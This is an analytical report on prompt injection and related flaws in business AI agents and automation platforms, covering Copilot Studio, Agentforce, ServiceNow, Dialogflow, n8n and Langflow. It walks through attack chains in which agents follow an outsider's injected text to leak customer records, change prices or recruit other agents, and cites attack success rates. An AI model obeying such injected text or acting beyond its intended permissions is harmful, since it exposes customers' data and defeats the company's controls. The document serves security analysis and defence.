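Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, call a workflow hijackable if an outsider's text enters the prompt, sensitive credentials are within reach while the workflow runs, and the agent is able to obtain and disclose them. Naor Paz, chief executive of the start-up Capsule Security, gives a broader version in VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), with private data of any kind in place of credentials. The article calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". For a data leak, the conditions are:

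- **Input:** an outsider can get text into the model's prompt.
- **Access:** the agent can read something that the outsider may not.
- **Disclosure:** the agent can send or display data in a way that lets the outsider see it.

This kind of leak requires all three conditions at once, and the model must also follow the outsider's text.

| Workflow | Input | Access | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement workflow with fixed rules | No, since it has no model | Yes | Yes |
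| Agent that answers the public from a published price list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent that looks up customers and summarises complaints for a manager | Yes | Yes | Only through a hidden route, such as an outside picture |
| Support mailbox agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conditions can also be spread over several workflows. One employee might build a workflow, with no model in it, that copies web enquiries into the customer database. Another might later build an agent that reads the database and emails customers. The first builder has no agent to worry about, and the second may believe the agent reads only internal records.

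According to VentureBeat, most agents in business use meet all three conditions, because the combination makes them useful. The article gives no count, but its reasoning fits the support mailbox. The company can narrow each condition, for example by limiting which records the agent can read, but it can't remove one entirely without preventing the agent from doing part of its work.

The test covers only data theft. An agent that cannot disclose data may still be able to delete a record or issue a refund on a stranger's instructions.

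### Zenity's copy of a published agent

In early 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a replica of a customer-service agent and tried the full chain on it. The consultancy McKinsey & Co had built the original in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft had presented it on its official YouTube channel to show what the platform could do. The agent took in customers' emails, filled in missing details from customer data and forwarded each request to the right employee.

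The replica ran whenever anyone emailed its mailbox. It could read a file of account owners in customer support, and it had a tool for retrieving records from Salesforce, where the test company kept its customer data. In the attack described in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. They then requested the file by name, and the agent sent back all of it. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity put the limit for a single email at around 100. Finally, the researchers told the agent to use its Salesforce tool and received dozens of complete customer records, as many as one email could hold.

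Nobody on the receiving side had to open a message, click a link or approve anything, so researchers call such attacks "zero-click". A company also gains little by keeping an agent's design secret. The attackers didn't know the names of the replica's files and tools at the start, and they got them from the agent in the first step.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, and Zenity found the next day that its original emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 reward. It did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier, a filter that tries to recognise hostile text before it reaches the agent. Zenity argued that attackers could get past such a filter with different wording. This is plausible, but the article doesn't demonstrate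 a successful attack on the repaired platform.

The test shows what Copilot Studio allowed in early 2025 when a builder combined an open mailbox with access to customer data. It can't show how McKinsey's own agent would have behaved. That agent drew on several databases, while the replica used Salesforce, and McKinsey's agent may have had narrower permissions or extra checks. The test also doesn't suggest that anyone stole data from McKinsey or its clients.

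Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) offers an independent reading. Its author admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, having seen too much hype, but found this one sobering for anyone planning to introduce such agents. Tenable (2025), another security company, later attacked its own Copilot Studio travel agent, which had restrictive instructions.

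### ShareLeak and the argument over Microsoft's patch

Seven months after that fix, on 24 November 2025, Capsule Security found another way to get customer data out of a Copilot Studio agent and named it ShareLeak. This time the text arrived through a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within an organisation.

In Capsule's test, the attacker typed text imitating a system instruction into a public comment field. The platform combined the comment with the agent's own instructions without sanitizing or separating it, and the agent followed it. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the agent could then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and email them to the attacker.

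Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still left the organisation. The platform's data loss prevention, which is meant to stop leaks of sensitive information, did not react. VentureBeat explains that the email went out through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. It assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-21520 and a CVSS score of 7.5. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the catalogue entry that Microsoft filed, bases the score on an attacker being able to exploit the flaw over a network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by a user. Microsoft rated the damage to confidentiality as high but recorded no effect on the system's integrity or availability. Customers had nothing to install because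 Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers.

Capsule called the catalogue number "highly unusual" for a prompt injection on an agent-building platform. The number means Microsoft accepted the problem as a flaw in its product rather than a mistake by the agent's builder.

Accounts differ on whether the patch worked. Readers could easily take "exfiltrated anyway" in VentureBeat's headline to mean that it failed. Claw Times, a news aggregator, reported that the patch had not fully prevented exfiltration. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, goes further, stating that attackers exploited the flaws in practice and that data leaked "despite patches".

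Capsule says ShareLeak has been patched, according to IT Brief UK, and Microsoft's catalogue entry lists an official fix. Neither company's statement supports the claim that data still got out after the patch. In the body of the VentureBeat article, "anyway" means that data left during Capsule's test even though the system had raised a safety flag. The article describes no test in which data got past the patch. The patch probably stopped the attack Capsule reported, but neither company's statement offers evidence of how well it copes with reworded attacks.

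### One Salesforce form and three ways out

Capsule published a second finding, PipeLeak, on the same day in April 2026. It affected Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker left instructions in a public form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent to review the new enquiry, the agent retrieved other people's records and emailed them out. The attacker needed no login, and the employee saw no sign that data had been sent out. Capsule looked for a limit on how many records the agent would send and found none.

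According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to confirm the agent's actions. When Capsule published, Salesforce had not issued a catalogue number or an advisory. Paz objected that a person who approves every operation is doing the agent's work. His objection has some force when an agent handles a busy mailbox, but less in the rare case when it tries to send many customers' records to an unfamiliar address.

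Salesforce seems to have addressed its flaw since. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that the company "remediated the specific scenario described" and turned on confirmation by default for agents' email actions. Claw Times is not a strong source, given its account of the Microsoft patch, but CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also reports that both companies had addressed their flaws. In August 2025, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company had already made confirmation compulsory for eight actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, but not for sending an email.

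PipeLeak was the second of three Agentforce leaks that researchers disclosed within about a year. All three started with text in a lead form.

| Leak | Found by | Made public | How the data left | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Noma Security | September 2025 | Web addresses, helped by an expired domain | Enforced a list of trusted addresses and secured the domain again |
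| PipeLeak | Capsule Security | April 2026 | Email sent with the agent's own tool | Human confirmation, reportedly now the default for email |
| SalesBleed | Zenity | September 2026 | DNS lookups, which computers use to find a website's network address | Closed the gap on 18 August 2026 |

ForcedLeak had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses an agent could use. PipeLeak avoided that restriction because it didn't need a web address. SalesBleed, Poireault reports, bypassed the control on trusted addresses and extracted company names and deal sizes. Zenity pointed out that the same method could have extracted anything else the agent's query tool could read.

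Each of these fixes dealt mainly with one route by which data could leave. This approach prevents leaks only if the supplier finds every such route, because an attacker can use any that remains open. The other two conditions remained. Agentforce still had to read what strangers typed into forms, because companies want their sales enquiries processed, and it still had access to customer records.

Microsoft has had similar problems with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. In June 2025 it patched EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability with a severity score of 9.3. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attack chains in the same product that use incoming emails to extract data. Because this version of Copilot is a finished assistant, builders' choices can't explain the recurrence.

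### Hijackable workflows on GitHub and n8n

Tests on a single agent can't show how common the problem is. Fendley and colleagues searched on a large scale for hijackable workflows among n8n's public templates and on GitHub, where developers automate tasks such as sorting bug reports and reviewing code. They then tried to hijack the workflows they found.

The attacker here is an outsider with no special rights. On n8n, this person has no account in the company's workspace and can't run, edit or approve a workflow. They can only do what any member of the public can, such as send an email, submit a form or update a record in a connected service. The workflow's owner is honest, and the agent has its access for a legitimate reason.

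The attack counts as successful if the outsider's text makes the agent do one of three things during a normal run:

- leak a password, token or other secret
- read or change data that outsiders can't reach
- send requests of the attacker's choosing to a connected service

In some workflows, an outsider's message starts the run directly. In others, an employee looks at the message first and then starts the run. The researchers identify two ways this check can fail. The message can contain text that a person is unlikely to notice but the model still reads, and an attacker may be able to change the content after the employee has checked it.

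The researchers hijacked 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight n8n templates. They reportedly searched 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 templates, so the shares hijacked would be about 3.7% and 0.09%. The vulnerable workflows used two official n8n nodes and 15 popular GitHub components, including official ones for Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Snowflake paid rewards for the reports, and many affected suppliers issued fixes.

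In the Gemini case, the developers had labelled the outsider's text as untrusted in the prompt and limited the agent to a short list of commands. The researchers still obtained credentials through a flaw that Google has since fixed. Adding "ignore any instructions in the email" to a prompt is a weaker version of the defence that failed there.

Neither share measures how many live business workflows have been compromised. GitHub projects differ a great deal from a support mailbox because they often invite comments from anyone, and their agents may run commands on a machine that holds credentials. Many also share the same components, so one flaw in a popular component can make hundreds of workflows vulnerable. The count then reflects how widely developers use that component.

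The n8n figure is limited in a different way because it covers only public templates, and the workflows that businesses run are mostly private. The templates have no customer data or live credentials attached. Thousands of companies may have copied one of the eight vulnerable templates, or none may have. Builders also change what they copy. For example, someone might take a template that the researchers had judged safe, which drafts replies for review, and let it send them directly and connect it to the customer database. Those changes would add two of the three conditions.

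These eight templates are far fewer than the 68.32% that Tang and colleagues counted, because that figure concerns only the end of the chain, while Fendley and colleagues required the whole chain and a working attack. Their count is a minimum, since a template that their tool failed to attack could still be vulnerable to a different attack.

### How often injected text works

Whether a model follows an outsider's text depends on the model, the surrounding software and the attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, measured this with 3,876 attack tasks in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and PayPal. An automatic check then inspects the state of the simulated service, for example to see whether a confidential file reached the attacker, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the model only talks about complying.

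In the tests most like the support mailbox case, an honest user gives the agent a legitimate task, but a third party has planted hostile instructions. These attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's ADK toolkit, at 55.7%. When the user was the attacker, the highest rate was 59.6%, for the OpenClaw agent running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even Claude Code, the most resistant agent, had a rate of just over 25%. The other models in the study included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their makers have since released newer ones.

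These averages combine many kinds of attack. Text planted in the agent's surroundings, such as an email or a calendar entry, worked less often than text planted in a tool's description or an add-on, so the success rate for a hostile email should be lower than the overall figure. But agents were more vulnerable in Gmail, WhatsApp and Calendar than in payment and shopping services, and they handled data exfiltration worse than requests for plainly offensive content. A request to send a customer's file looks much like ordinary office work, and the model has to detect that the recipient should not have the file.

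One of the benchmark's examples combines Salesforce with Gmail. The attacker plants an email thread in which the user appears to have approved a release of data. The thread doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a command to the model. The agent reads the thread, infers that it has permission, retrieves the records and sends them.

The researchers also found that agents built with the OpenAI and Google toolkits often refused only after carrying out the harmful action, probably because these agents issue several tool calls at once without evaluating the consequences of each. A refusal at the end of a logged conversation is therefore poor evidence that the agent leaked no data.

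The rates do not predict how often attacks would succeed against a particular mailbox. Chen and colleagues refined their attacks against a stand-in agent and kept the effective ones, so an average attacker would do worse. The tests also cover general agent toolkits and coding agents rather than Copilot Studio or Agentforce, whose suppliers add their own filters.

A low success rate can still be a serious problem, because an outsider can email a mailbox as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. The chance is lower if the emails are close copies, because an agent that resists one will probably resist the others. It is higher if the attacker can read the agent's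 replies and adapt the next email.

### Laboratory leaks and confirmed theft

In the Zenity and Capsule tests, researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves, and the published accounts name no company that lost data to an outsider by these methods. For ShareLeak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's status as "not exploited". CISA also recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment on 24 January 2026, almost three months before Capsule published the details. The OECD entry states that attackers used the flaws in practice, but it names no victim and should not outweigh these records.

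The companies behind the tests have a commercial interest in the results. Capsule Security (2026), whose product is meant to stop such attacks, announced its launch and $7 million in funding on the day it published ShareLeak and PipeLeak. This is a reason to discount adjectives such as "critical", but not the basic findings. Microsoft reproduced and paid for Zenity's result, and it later patched ShareLeak. Salesforce fixed the gap behind SalesBleed.

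Outsiders already write text for other people's AI systems to read. Microsoft found more than 50 unique prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries designed to bias the recommendations of AI assistants. The prompts were apparently meant to promote products, and the technique needs only freely available tools. These companies were not stealing records, but they got their text in front of models that someone else controls, which is also the first step in stealing records through an agent.

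The lack of named victims is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A stolen record leaves through a valid connection and an approved email action, so the logs show a normal lookup followed by a normal message. To notice the theft, a company would have to compare the content of outgoing emails with the identity of each recipient. VentureBeat advised organisations whose Copilot Studio agents respond to SharePoint forms to check the period from 24 November 2025 to 15 January 2026 for signs of compromise. But 24 November is only the day Capsule found the flaw, and an agent already answering forms before then may have been exposed from the day it went live.

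## Wrong actions: altered records, payments and agents

A hijacked agent can do damage without leaking any data, for example by editing records, issuing refunds or sending mail in the company's name. Preventing every data leak would not stop these attacks, because they break the integrity rule rather than the secrecy rule.

Google Cloud considers such "rogue actions" one of two agent risks that are both more likely and more damaging than the rest. Opportunities for these actions are also growing. According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), companies used AI mainly to look things up in 2025, but by 2026 they were deploying agents that change settings in live systems.

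### An editing tool that reached the price

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an AI travel agent that the company's researchers built as a test. It let customers book a trip, get a summary of a booking and make changes. The agent used three ready-made actions to create, get and update bookings in a SharePoint file, which contained invented names and card numbers. According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything.

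The attacker in this test was the customer in the chat, so nobody had to plant text in an email. The agent at first refused to list its tools, but described them all when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers then asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received the card details for each. They had given the agent an action that gets one item instead of a similar one that gets several, expecting this to limit a customer to one booking. The limit applied only to each call, so the agent got all three bookings by making three calls.

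The update action made the free trip possible. The researchers had included it so that customers could change details such as travel dates or the number of guests, but it could also change the price. When the researchers asked, the agent lowered the price from $1,000 to $0.

| Permission | Purpose | What it also allowed | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an item | Show customers their own booking | Reading any booking by its number, card details included | Only the signed-in customer's bookings, with card numbers in a separate store |
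| Update an item | Change dates or guests | Overwriting the price | Write access to those fields only |

Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to broad permissions and the way the agent interpreted instructions, rather than to the platform's code. The builder can do far more about the permissions than about the agent's interpretation. The identity check was only a sentence in the prompt, which the model could disregard. But if the agent's connection doesn't have permission to change the price, SharePoint will reject the change regardless of the model's output. Tenable recommends limiting updates to particular fields or values, even if the company has to split its data to do so.

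The "free trip" was a changed number in a test file. At a real company, a billing workflow that reads the price from such a file would charge the customer nothing. If a separate booking system holds the price, the change might cause only a confusing mismatch.

An altered record can also make another workflow unsafe. Suppose the customer support employee gives the mailbox agent an update tool so that customers can correct their phone numbers, and the tool can also change email addresses. An attacker could get the agent to replace customer B's address with the attacker's own. The fixed-rule acknowledgement workflow was safe against forged senders because it replied to the address in the database. It would now send replies meant for B to the attacker, even though the workflow itself had not changed.

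### One agent recruits another

An agent with only harmless tools may still cause harm, because some platforms let agents pass tasks to each other. Before finding BodySnatcher, Aaron Costello showed how an attacker could exploit this in ServiceNow's Now Assist, using a method AppOmni calls second-order prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions in a record, and they take effect when someone with greater access rights has an agent read it.

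Costello created a test user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, using other agents if necessary. An administrator then set an agent to work on the new ticket. That agent was designed to read and summarise tickets, so the platform brought in a second agent that could create and update records. The confidential text ended up in the test user's ticket, where that user could read it.

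ServiceNow's access rules did not fail here. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction, and the administrator was entitled to read both tickets. Running as the current user kept Owen out of the customer database because he had fewer rights than Ruth, but it offers no protection when the current user has more rights than whoever wrote the text the agent reads.

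The agents leaked the ticket by editing a record, without using email or an outside web address. In other tests, Costello got them to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outsider. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

The attack relied on three default settings:

- The model supports agent discovery, which lets the platform look for other agents that can help. Both models that customers could select as the default did.
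- Agents that a company publishes to the same channel, such as the same chat window, automatically join one team.
- Each published agent is discoverable by the rest of its team.

ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that this behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company planned no other changes. ServiceNow's position is reasonable for each setting alone, since cooperating agents have to be able to find each other. It is less convincing for the settings combined, because a customer who publishes a ticket summariser and a record editor to the same chat window may never have decided to connect them. Microsoft, by contrast, accepted the ShareLeak injection as a flaw in its own product.

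Customers therefore have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends separate agent teams for separate tasks and supervised mode for any tool that edits records or sends email. In supervised mode, the user reviews each action before it happens. AppOmni says the attack works only when tools run without this review, but the review helps only if the administrator notices that a request to categorise a ticket has led to an edit. One system setting makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any of them does. It is off by default and should stay off. Because of BodySnatcher, ServiceNow later removed the record-editing agent used in this test.

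Copilot Studio has a comparable feature, also on by default in new agents when Zenity tested it. In Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, an attacker with access to the company's environment linked their own agent to a customer-support agent and sent emails from the official support address, without using prompt injection. The email tool, like Ruth's lookup tool, ran on its builder's connection. The call appeared in the calling agent's log but not on the support agent's activity page. Zenity, whose own product displays such links, advises builders to switch the feature off before publishing an agent.

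### Changing the agent itself

Someone with permission to edit an agent can change its instructions, tools or code without having to trick it. The change then affects everyone who uses the agent.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) showed that someone with permission to edit one agent in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for chat and voice agents, could tamper with others in the same project. Builders can give agents Code Blocks, short programs that run during a conversation, for instance to check what a user has typed. Google ran the Code Blocks of all agents in a customer's project in one shared environment, which the customer could not inspect. Working in their own project, the researchers edited one agent to add a Code Block that altered the shared software. They could then read conversations with the other agents in that environment and make those agents post any message, such as a request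 to log in again.

Varonis says an attacker could have taken control of every agent in the project. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affected only agents with Code Blocks and that the attacker needed edit rights on one of them. The attacker would therefore most likely be a malicious employee or someone using a stolen developer account, a much smaller group than the people who can email a support mailbox. Still, an administrator who lets a colleague edit one chatbot's script would hardly expect this to give the colleague control of the others.

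The attack was also easy to hide. After changing the shared software, the attacker could restore the original Code Block, and the agent would look normal in Google's console while the altered software kept running. Customers' logs recorded neither the altered software nor the injected code. They could show that someone had updated the agent, so Varonis advises looking for updates by unusual users or at unusual times.

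Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a spokesperson said that Google knew of no customer compromise and that "no customer action is required". Varonis says that both companies recommend checking past updates for suspicious changes. Both statements can be true if Google meant only that customers had nothing to install. Varonis also knew of no attacks before the fix, but this is weaker reassurance than usual because the logs contain so little.

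Two other flaws in Dialogflow CX had a similar effect. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how people allowed to edit an agent's webhooks (its connections to outside services) could extend their rights from that agent to the project. Google fixed this in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes how a user with certain roles could potentially take over a project by importing a specially made playbook, the file that structures an agent's conversations. Google patched that flaw, which had a severity score of 9.4, on 15 March 2026. Rogue Agent received no CVE number, so a company that follows only the public catalogue would have missed it.

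Edit rights matter even on a platform without such flaws. Suppose Ruth lets a colleague edit her agent so he can improve the wording of its replies. Depending on the platform, he may also be able to add a tool or change who receives the emails, while the agent still runs on Ruth's connection.

### What happens after the model answers

Whether a wrong output does harm depends on what the workflow does with it. In the 6,003 public n8n templates that Tang and colleagues studied, the model's main task was writing text in 31.12%, extracting information in 18.34%, planning and carrying out tasks in 16.64%, classifying in 9.68%, and answering questions in 8.51%. Another model assigned these labels. The researchers checked 200 templates by hand and found that 192 were labeled correctly.

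The researchers then traced where the model's output could go.

| Path from the model | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To an outside action, through at least one logic or checking node | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Directly to an outside action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| To an outside action, with human approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| To no outside action that the researchers found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
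| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

The first three rows add up to 4,268 templates in which the output can reach an outside action. Just under 4% of these have an approval gate, and even that figure may overstate the protection, because a template counted if it had one gated path, and its other paths may have no gate. The logic counted in the first row may not catch errors either. For example, an If node that sends invoices one way and complaints another counts as logic, but it doesn't check whether the model was right.

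Other features of the method make the templates look riskier than they are. The researchers counted an approval only if its wording or node type made it explicit. They counted any node that may contact another service as an outside action, probably including some that only fetch data or save a draft.

Provision for failure was more common than approval, though still limited. In all, 1,829 templates (30.5%) used at least one of n8n's error-handling features, and in 684 (11.4%) the researchers could link such a feature to the model's output. Across the templates they found 5,383 instances, some of which fall under more than one type:

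- 2,608 set what happens after a node fails, which can mean carrying on or taking a separate error path
- 1,854 retry the failed step
- 1,575 make a node pass something on even when it has no data
- 111 deliberately stop the run with an error
- 100 are error triggers, which start a workflow when another one fails, often to alert someone
- 31 deal with the failure of a smaller workflow that the main one has called

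At most 100 templates, or 1.7%, can therefore contain an error trigger. The share among live systems may be higher, because builders can keep alerts in a separate workflow that isn't included in the published template. Tang and colleagues also conclude that structured fallback paths, which give a workflow a safe action to take when the model fails, are relatively uncommon.

Several popular settings keep a workflow running when stopping might be safer. If the customer lookup in the support workflow returns nothing and the run continues, the model writes a reply without the customer's record and may invent the details. Retrying a lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment can pay an invoice twice if the first payment went through and the confirmation was lost.

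### How an honest mistake spreads

Most error handling responds to technical failures, such as a service that doesn't respond or a reply in the wrong format, but a model can return a correctly formatted answer that is false. One of the templates that Tang and colleagues studied in detail handles invoices that staff upload to Slack. Software turns each scanned invoice into text, and a model extracts fields such as the supplier and the amount due. The workflow then repairs the format, checks for duplicates, compares the invoice with existing records and sends ambiguous cases to a person to decide.

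This template is more careful than most, but none of its automatic checks fully compares the extracted fields with the original invoice. Suppose the model reads an amount of 1,450 euros as 14,500. The number has a valid format, and if the invoice is new, the database contains no record that contradicts it, so the workflow stores the wrong amount. A second workflow might then use it to schedule a payment, and a third to prepare the monthly cash forecast. Neither reads the invoice, so both use the wrong amount as if it were correct.

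An attacker could exploit the same gap by sending an invoice with text that makes the model record a false amount. In either case, the next node receives only the wrong number, with no indication of the cause. Checking the amount against the original invoice, or requiring a person to approve payments above a set limit, would catch many errors of both kinds.

Attackers can keep trying and choose the value that pays them most, whereas accidental errors are scattered and often harmless. But errors happen even when no outsider has access to the workflow. If a company processes 2,000 invoices a month and the model misreads the amount in 0.5% of them, the company will store about ten wrong amounts a month. Clerks make mistakes too, but a clerk who knows the supplier may question a bill that is ten times the usual size.

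### Noticing and undoing a wrong action

Some wrong actions are discovered quickly. A supplier who isn't paid will complain, but a customer whose trip cost nothing has no reason to. An attacker who can choose the action will prefer one the victim is unlikely to notice, such as a small discount or an extra permission on an unused account.

Logs may not reveal a hijacked agent's edit because, like a leak, it looks like normal activity. An investigator who suspects a leak can search outgoing messages for data that shouldn't be there. A wrong edit is harder to detect because it replaces the old value, and the new value could be legitimate. A price of $0, for example, could be a promotion. To recognise it as wrong, someone has to know what the price was or who was authorised to change it.

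A leak is worse than a wrong edit in one respect, because nobody can make leaked data secret again. But a leak leaves the company's own records correct, and the company can limit some of the damage, for example by having banks replace the cards. It can reverse a wrong edit only if it still has the old value and knows which records changed. Restoring last week's backup would bring back the price but erase a week of legitimate bookings. It also wouldn't recall the emails and payments that other workflows had already sent based on the wrong record.

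Changes to the agent itself can be even harder to undo, because fixing the parts a builder can see may not fix the software that runs the agent. In the Dialogflow attack, deleting the malicious Code Block would have left the altered software in place, and the customer could neither see nor repair that software.

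## Flaws in the platform and malicious add-ons

Only Google could fix the shared software behind its customers' Dialogflow agents. A company that runs n8n, Langflow or Flowise on its own server has to install patches itself, and has had to do so often. All three products have had flaws that allowed remote code execution, some without a login. An attacker who exploits one of these flaws doesn't need to fool a model, because the server holds every builder's connections to other services.

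### Why these platforms keep running attackers' code

Running users' code is part of what these products are for, so removing the features that allow it would remove much of the product. An n8n builder can put an expression, a short formula that the server evaluates, into a node's settings, for example to insert a customer's first name into a greeting. Code nodes hold longer programs. Langflow builders can write their own components in Python, and one Flowise node has a language model write a Python program, which the server then runs.

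Safety therefore depends on login checks, which control who may submit code, and on isolation (often called sandboxing), which limits what the code can reach while it runs. Both are difficult. The platform has to accept some requests from people without accounts, such as customers filling in a form, and the supplier can't isolate workflow code completely because it has to read data and contact other services. Some platforms instead block instructions known to be dangerous, which works only if the supplier has thought of every way to write them.

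Attackers' main target is the stored credentials. Raj and Plate (2026) explain in *n8mare on auth street* that n8n encrypts each credential before saving it and decrypts it with a master key when a workflow runs. Because workflows run unattended, the server must be able to use the key by itself. Code that runs with the server's rights can generally use the key too.

### Expressions and forms in n8n

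In December 2025, n8n disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, through which a specially written expression could run commands on the server's operating system. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8, just below critical. The attacker needs an account, but this is weak protection because a company that wants its staff to automate their own work gives many of them accounts, and stealing one password would be enough. The intruder could then reach credentials that the account's owner has no right to use.

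The first fix was incomplete, and n8n later had to block more expressions that could still reach the operating system (CVE-2026-25049). The attacker again needed an account with permission to create or edit workflows.

Attackers can exploit Ni8mare (CVE-2026-21858) without an account. The security company Cyera found the flaw, and n8n published the details on 7 January 2026. When a visitor uploads a file through an n8n form, the server keeps a record of the file. Vulnerable versions didn't check that a request really contained an upload, so an attacker could overwrite that record and make it point to a file already on the server. The workflow then handled the server's file as if the visitor had sent it. According to Rapid7, an attacker who obtained the right files could forge an administrator's login and then run commands through one of the flaws that require an account.

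| Flaw | Score | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | 8.8 | An account | Commands on the server | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2025-68668 (N8scape) | 9.9 | An account that can edit workflows | Commands on the server | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-21877 | 9.9 | An account | Code run by the n8n service | 1.121.3 |
| CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | 10.0 | A suitable public form, but no account | The server's files, and sometimes administrator access | 1.121.0 |

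Version 1.121.0 fixed Ni8mare but not the expression flaw, while 1.120.4 did the reverse. A user who wanted to upgrade only once asked on n8n's forum for the earliest release with both fixes (*Which n8n version fixes both CVE-2026-21858 and CVE-2025-68613?*). According to the version numbers in the question, that was 1.121.1, but it still had the two other flaws in the table.

### How dangerous Ni8mare was in practice

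Horizon3.ai, a company that tests its customers' defences, thought the alarm was overdone. King (2026), in *The Ni8mare Test*, argues that few real servers meet the two prerequisites for an attack. The server must have a form that anyone can open without logging in, and the attacker needs a way to get the file's contents back. None of the company's customers met both, even those running vulnerable versions. King still recommends updating, but not necessarily before more pressing work.

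heise online's *Critical vulnerability in automation tool* answers that this may hold for Ni8mare alone but is deceptive once an attacker combines it with CVE-2025-68613. A public demonstration had already done so. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* confirms that the combination gives an outsider remote code execution without a login.

heise online is right about the damage, but its argument doesn't refute King's. The combined attack starts by reading a file through a form, so it has the same two prerequisites. Adding the second flaw makes a break-in worse without making more servers vulnerable. King's evidence is limited too, since the customers of a security-testing firm are probably more careful than most. King also found only 76 servers with n8n's chatbot component among some 70,000 visible online, but a chatbot is just one way to get a file back.

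n8n's *Security Advisory* states a narrower condition: an active workflow that starts with a form submission and ends by returning a file to the visitor. A company that checked only for this pattern could miss the chatbot route that King describes.

Nobody seems to have counted the servers that met the conditions. Censys, which scans the internet, found 26,512 exposed n8n hosts running unpatched versions, and Aviatrix repeats a figure of about 59,500 for 11 January. Raj and Plate cite Cyera's estimate of more than 100,000 vulnerable servers, which exceeds King's total for all visible n8n servers. These figures are based on software versions and don't account for forms, so an outsider could probably have broken into far fewer servers.

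### Langflow's repeated flaw

Langflow can check whether a builder's Python component is valid. According to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*, this check ran the submitted code, and its web address accepted requests from anyone. Attackers were exploiting one version of this problem, CVE-2025-3248, by April 2025.

In July 2025, researchers at Trend Micro reported two more flaws at the same address through the Zero Day Initiative, the company's programme for reporting flaws to suppliers. CVE-2026-0768 concerned the submitted code itself, and CVE-2026-0770 concerned a second field in the request. The programme asked for updates in September and for a fix in October, then published both flaws on 9 January 2026 with no fix available. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) could recommend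 only that owners restrict access to the product.

Two sources give different affected versions for CVE-2026-0770, so Langflow owners would have struggled to work out whether they were safe. ProjectDiscovery's *Langflow < 1.3.0* (2026) lists versions before 1.3.0, while AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* lists 1.7.3 and earlier and adds that no patch existed on 27 July.

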